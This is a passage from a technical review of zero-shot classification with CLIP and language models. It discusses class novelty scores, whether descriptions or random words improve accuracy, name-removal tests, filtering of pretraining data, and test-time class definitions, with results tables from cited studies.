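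Heyden and colleagues also propose measuring how new a class is by the share of its text embedding that can't be written as a linear combination of the seen classes' embeddings. This share runs from 0 for a class the seen classes cover completely to 1 for one they don't cover at all. Among the unseen animals, dolphins and giraffes score near zero and blue whales score highest, and accuracy tends to fall as the score rises. The measure is a useful guide to difficulty, but it captures novelty relative to the 40 seen animals, and CLIP may have encountered all ten unseen ones in pretraining.

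### Whether the descriptions matter

A classic zero-shot classifier needs class descriptions, and methods that add descriptions to CLIP may seem to need them too. DCLIP, a popular one, prompts a language model for what each class looks like and uses sentences such as "a waffle, which has a round shape". It scores each class by averaging the image's similarity to all the sentences for that class.

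In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the class name but followed it with random words or characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj", instead of a description. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with the same CLIP model.

| Text for each class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name only | 57.3% |
| Name and descriptions from a language model | 58.6% |
| Name and descriptions drawn at random, the same ones for every class | 58.2% |
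| Name and random words or characters | 58.6% |
| Name and broad category, such as "food" | 59.0% |
| Name, broad category and random words or characters | 59.5% |
| The same, plus descriptions from a language model | 60.2% |

Random text did as well as the descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because several variations on a name give a steadier embedding than one sentence. Adding the broad category helped by clarifying ambiguous names. On satellite images, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. The last row suggests that real descriptions may still add a little.

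Other researchers removed the class name and kept the descriptions. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that changing or deleting the adjectives lowered scores by at most about 4 points on a version of ImageNet, while deleting the names lowered them by up to 40.5. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) reports that scores fell significantly on six datasets of closely related classes. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), a CLIP model scored 55.3% on ImageNet with names only, 59.5% with names and descriptions, and 15.5% with descriptions only.

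That last figure is still about 150 times chance, so CLIP can extract some information from a description, but a classifier trained to do so can extract much more. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) compares CLIP with EmDepart, a zero-shot method that learns to match images with documents about each class. Both used the documents, first with the class names and then without them.

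| Dataset | CLIP: with / without names | EmDepart: with / without names |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 92.2% / 47.2% | 84.8% / 68.5% |
| CUB | 57.6% / 14.1% | 51.9% / 43.2% |
| Flowers | 71.0% / 18.2% | 67.3% / 56.4% |

CLIP leads on every dataset when it is given the class names, but trails by 21 to 38 points without them. Ranking models by ordinary zero-shot accuracy would therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for classes whose names the model doesn't recognise. EmDepart also loses accuracy without the names, so they add information even for a method built around documents.

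These experiments leave open whether CLIP can use descriptions when it also has a class name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) tests this by giving each class one sentence with its name and describing it without the name in all the others. Random text no longer helps, because it can't produce variations on the name. For each photograph, the method then selects the descriptions that best separate the classes most easily confused. "Sailing through the air" distinguishes an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" does not. Compared with using the language model's own choice of descriptions, this raised accuracy from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet and from 51.8% to 53.8% on CUB. Well-chosen descriptions therefore help a little, but the method is few-shot because it picks them using a few labelled photographs of each class.

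### Making classes new again

The most direct way to ensure that test classes are absent from training is to filter them out of the pretraining data and train the model again. Gowda and colleagues' comparison in video included a method that had done this on a small scale. For a web-scale model, it takes a great deal of computation. Radford and colleagues point out that the tester would have to know every future test in advance or retrain for each new one, and their largest ResNet took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors, equivalent to about 29 years on one. Searching existing training data for classes that happen to be missing takes less computation, and Udandarao and colleagues did this incidentally in their zero-pair column.

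A filter that deletes every pair whose caption contains "zebra" still misses photographs of zebras captioned "our safari". Udandarao and colleagues found no shared concept between image and text in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection. The share was lowest in LAION-400M, but still amounted to 22 million pairs. An image tagger would catch some of the missed photographs but makes errors of its own. A filter that is too broad may also remove horses, and the model then loses knowledge that a zero-shot classifier is supposed to use.

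Another way is to test on things that appeared after the model's training data were collected. The images in Let It Wag! date from after January 2023, which reduces the risk that models trained on them, but their classes are old, with a median of about 98 matching pairs in LAION-400M. This test needs new classes, like the celebrations of Germany's 2014 World Cup win that Fu and colleagues mention. Such classes are mostly products and events, so they provide little evidence about animals or plants, and the test no longer works for newer models trained on data that include them. Some information about new classes is also available before they appear. A new car usually resembles last year's version and shares most of its name, and the press may have shown pictures of it before the launch.

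The tester can instead keep familiar classes but remove their names, as in the comparison of CLIP and EmDepart. This takes almost no effort and shows whether a model can work from the description. An invented name, such as "dax" for the zebra, does the same and still gives the model a label to output. In both cases, the animal's appearance remains familiar. A model can also guess from a description such as "a horse-like animal with black and white stripes" that a zebra is meant, and then use what it knows about zebras.

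Testing a model on invented classes ensures that it did not see them during pretraining. Some studies of new combinations, such as *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, used artificial images, which let the tester decide exactly what training includes. However, success with artificial scenes may not carry over to photographs of birds. A model pretrained on web data also keeps its knowledge of colours and shapes, although zero-shot tests usually allow familiar attributes.

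### Definitions supplied at test time

For text, the tester can keep a class's name and change its definition. People often use language models as classifiers in the same way. They define, say, harassment for their website, then ask the model whether a message fits the definition.

Yin and colleagues studied an early version of these tests, in which a model classifies a text by judging whether a statement such as "this text is about sports" follows from it. They compared this with a version that replaced the class name with its WordNet definition, which for sports is "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition".

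| Task | Name | Definition | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (accuracy) | 48.4 | 26.0 | 45.7 |
| Emotions (F1) | 18.3 | 9.0 | 25.2 |
| Needs in a disaster (F1) | 38.3 | 14.4 | 38.0 |

The figures are for a combination of three models. The definition alone did worse than the name for each model and for the combination on every task, twelve comparisons in all. A dictionary definition is more abstract than the texts it should match, so poor definitions may explain part of the loss. But the models had also learned from pretraining how people use the word "sports", and the definition did not make up for losing the word.

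Yin and colleagues also ran the restrictive version of the test. After training on five of the ten Yahoo topics, an ordinary BERT classifier correctly labelled 72.6% of texts about those five and 44.3% of texts about the others. The method based on statements scored 70.9% and 52.1%. It chose a seen topic over an unseen one only if the seen topic's probability was at least 0.05 higher, a correction much like calibrated stacking.

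Today's language models follow written definitions far better than BERT did, which makes it harder to tell whether a model applied the definition or relied on the usual meaning of the class name. The two usually lead to the same label. Suppose a company defines "spam" as any message that asks the reader for money, including genuine invoices, and 900 of 1,000 test messages get the same label under this definition and the everyday one. A model that ignores the company's definition and correctly applies the everyday one scores 90% overall but zero on the other 100 messages. The tester should therefore report accuracy on those 100 separately. Guessing would get about half of them right, so a score below 50% means that the model is relying more on the usual meaning than on the definition.

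This test needs no retraining and works on models whose training data are secret. Its main drawback is the work of writing the definitions and labelling the conflicting texts by hand, since existing labels follow the usual meaning. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have misinterpreted the definition or failed to recognise a request for money. The content of the definition is still familiar. A model that has already learned what invoices are doesn't need a new concept to label them spam, so the test mainly shows whether it can apply a description that conflicts with the class name.

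### When novelty does not matter

Many users don't care whether a class is new. Someone sorting holiday photographs by animal benefits from CLIP's knowledge of zebras wherever it came from, and doesn't have to collect labelled examples. The newer meaning of "zero-shot" is the relevant one for such users. Radford and colleagues measured the value of zero-shot classification in this sense by estimating how many labelled examples per class a simple classifier on the same features would need to match CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The median over their datasets was 5.4, and the range was from less than one to 184. CLIP also lost less accuracy than ordinary ImageNet classifiers when the pictures changed, for instance to sketches, closing up to 75% of the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and such variants.

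The argument is weaker for users whose classes are rare on the web. CLIP did worse than a classifier trained on one example per class for satellite images and flowers, and it was weak at detecting tumours in tissue samples. A factory that sorts parts by internal codes uses names that don't appear in captions, and *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* draws the same conclusion for custom objects, which CLIP would have to recognise from descriptions alone. These users can't judge from an ImageNet score how well the model will work for them, but they can find out by labelling a few hundred of their own images as a test set, without knowing what was in the pretraining data. This works only for classes they already have pictures of, so they can't use it to predict how the model will handle next year's classes.
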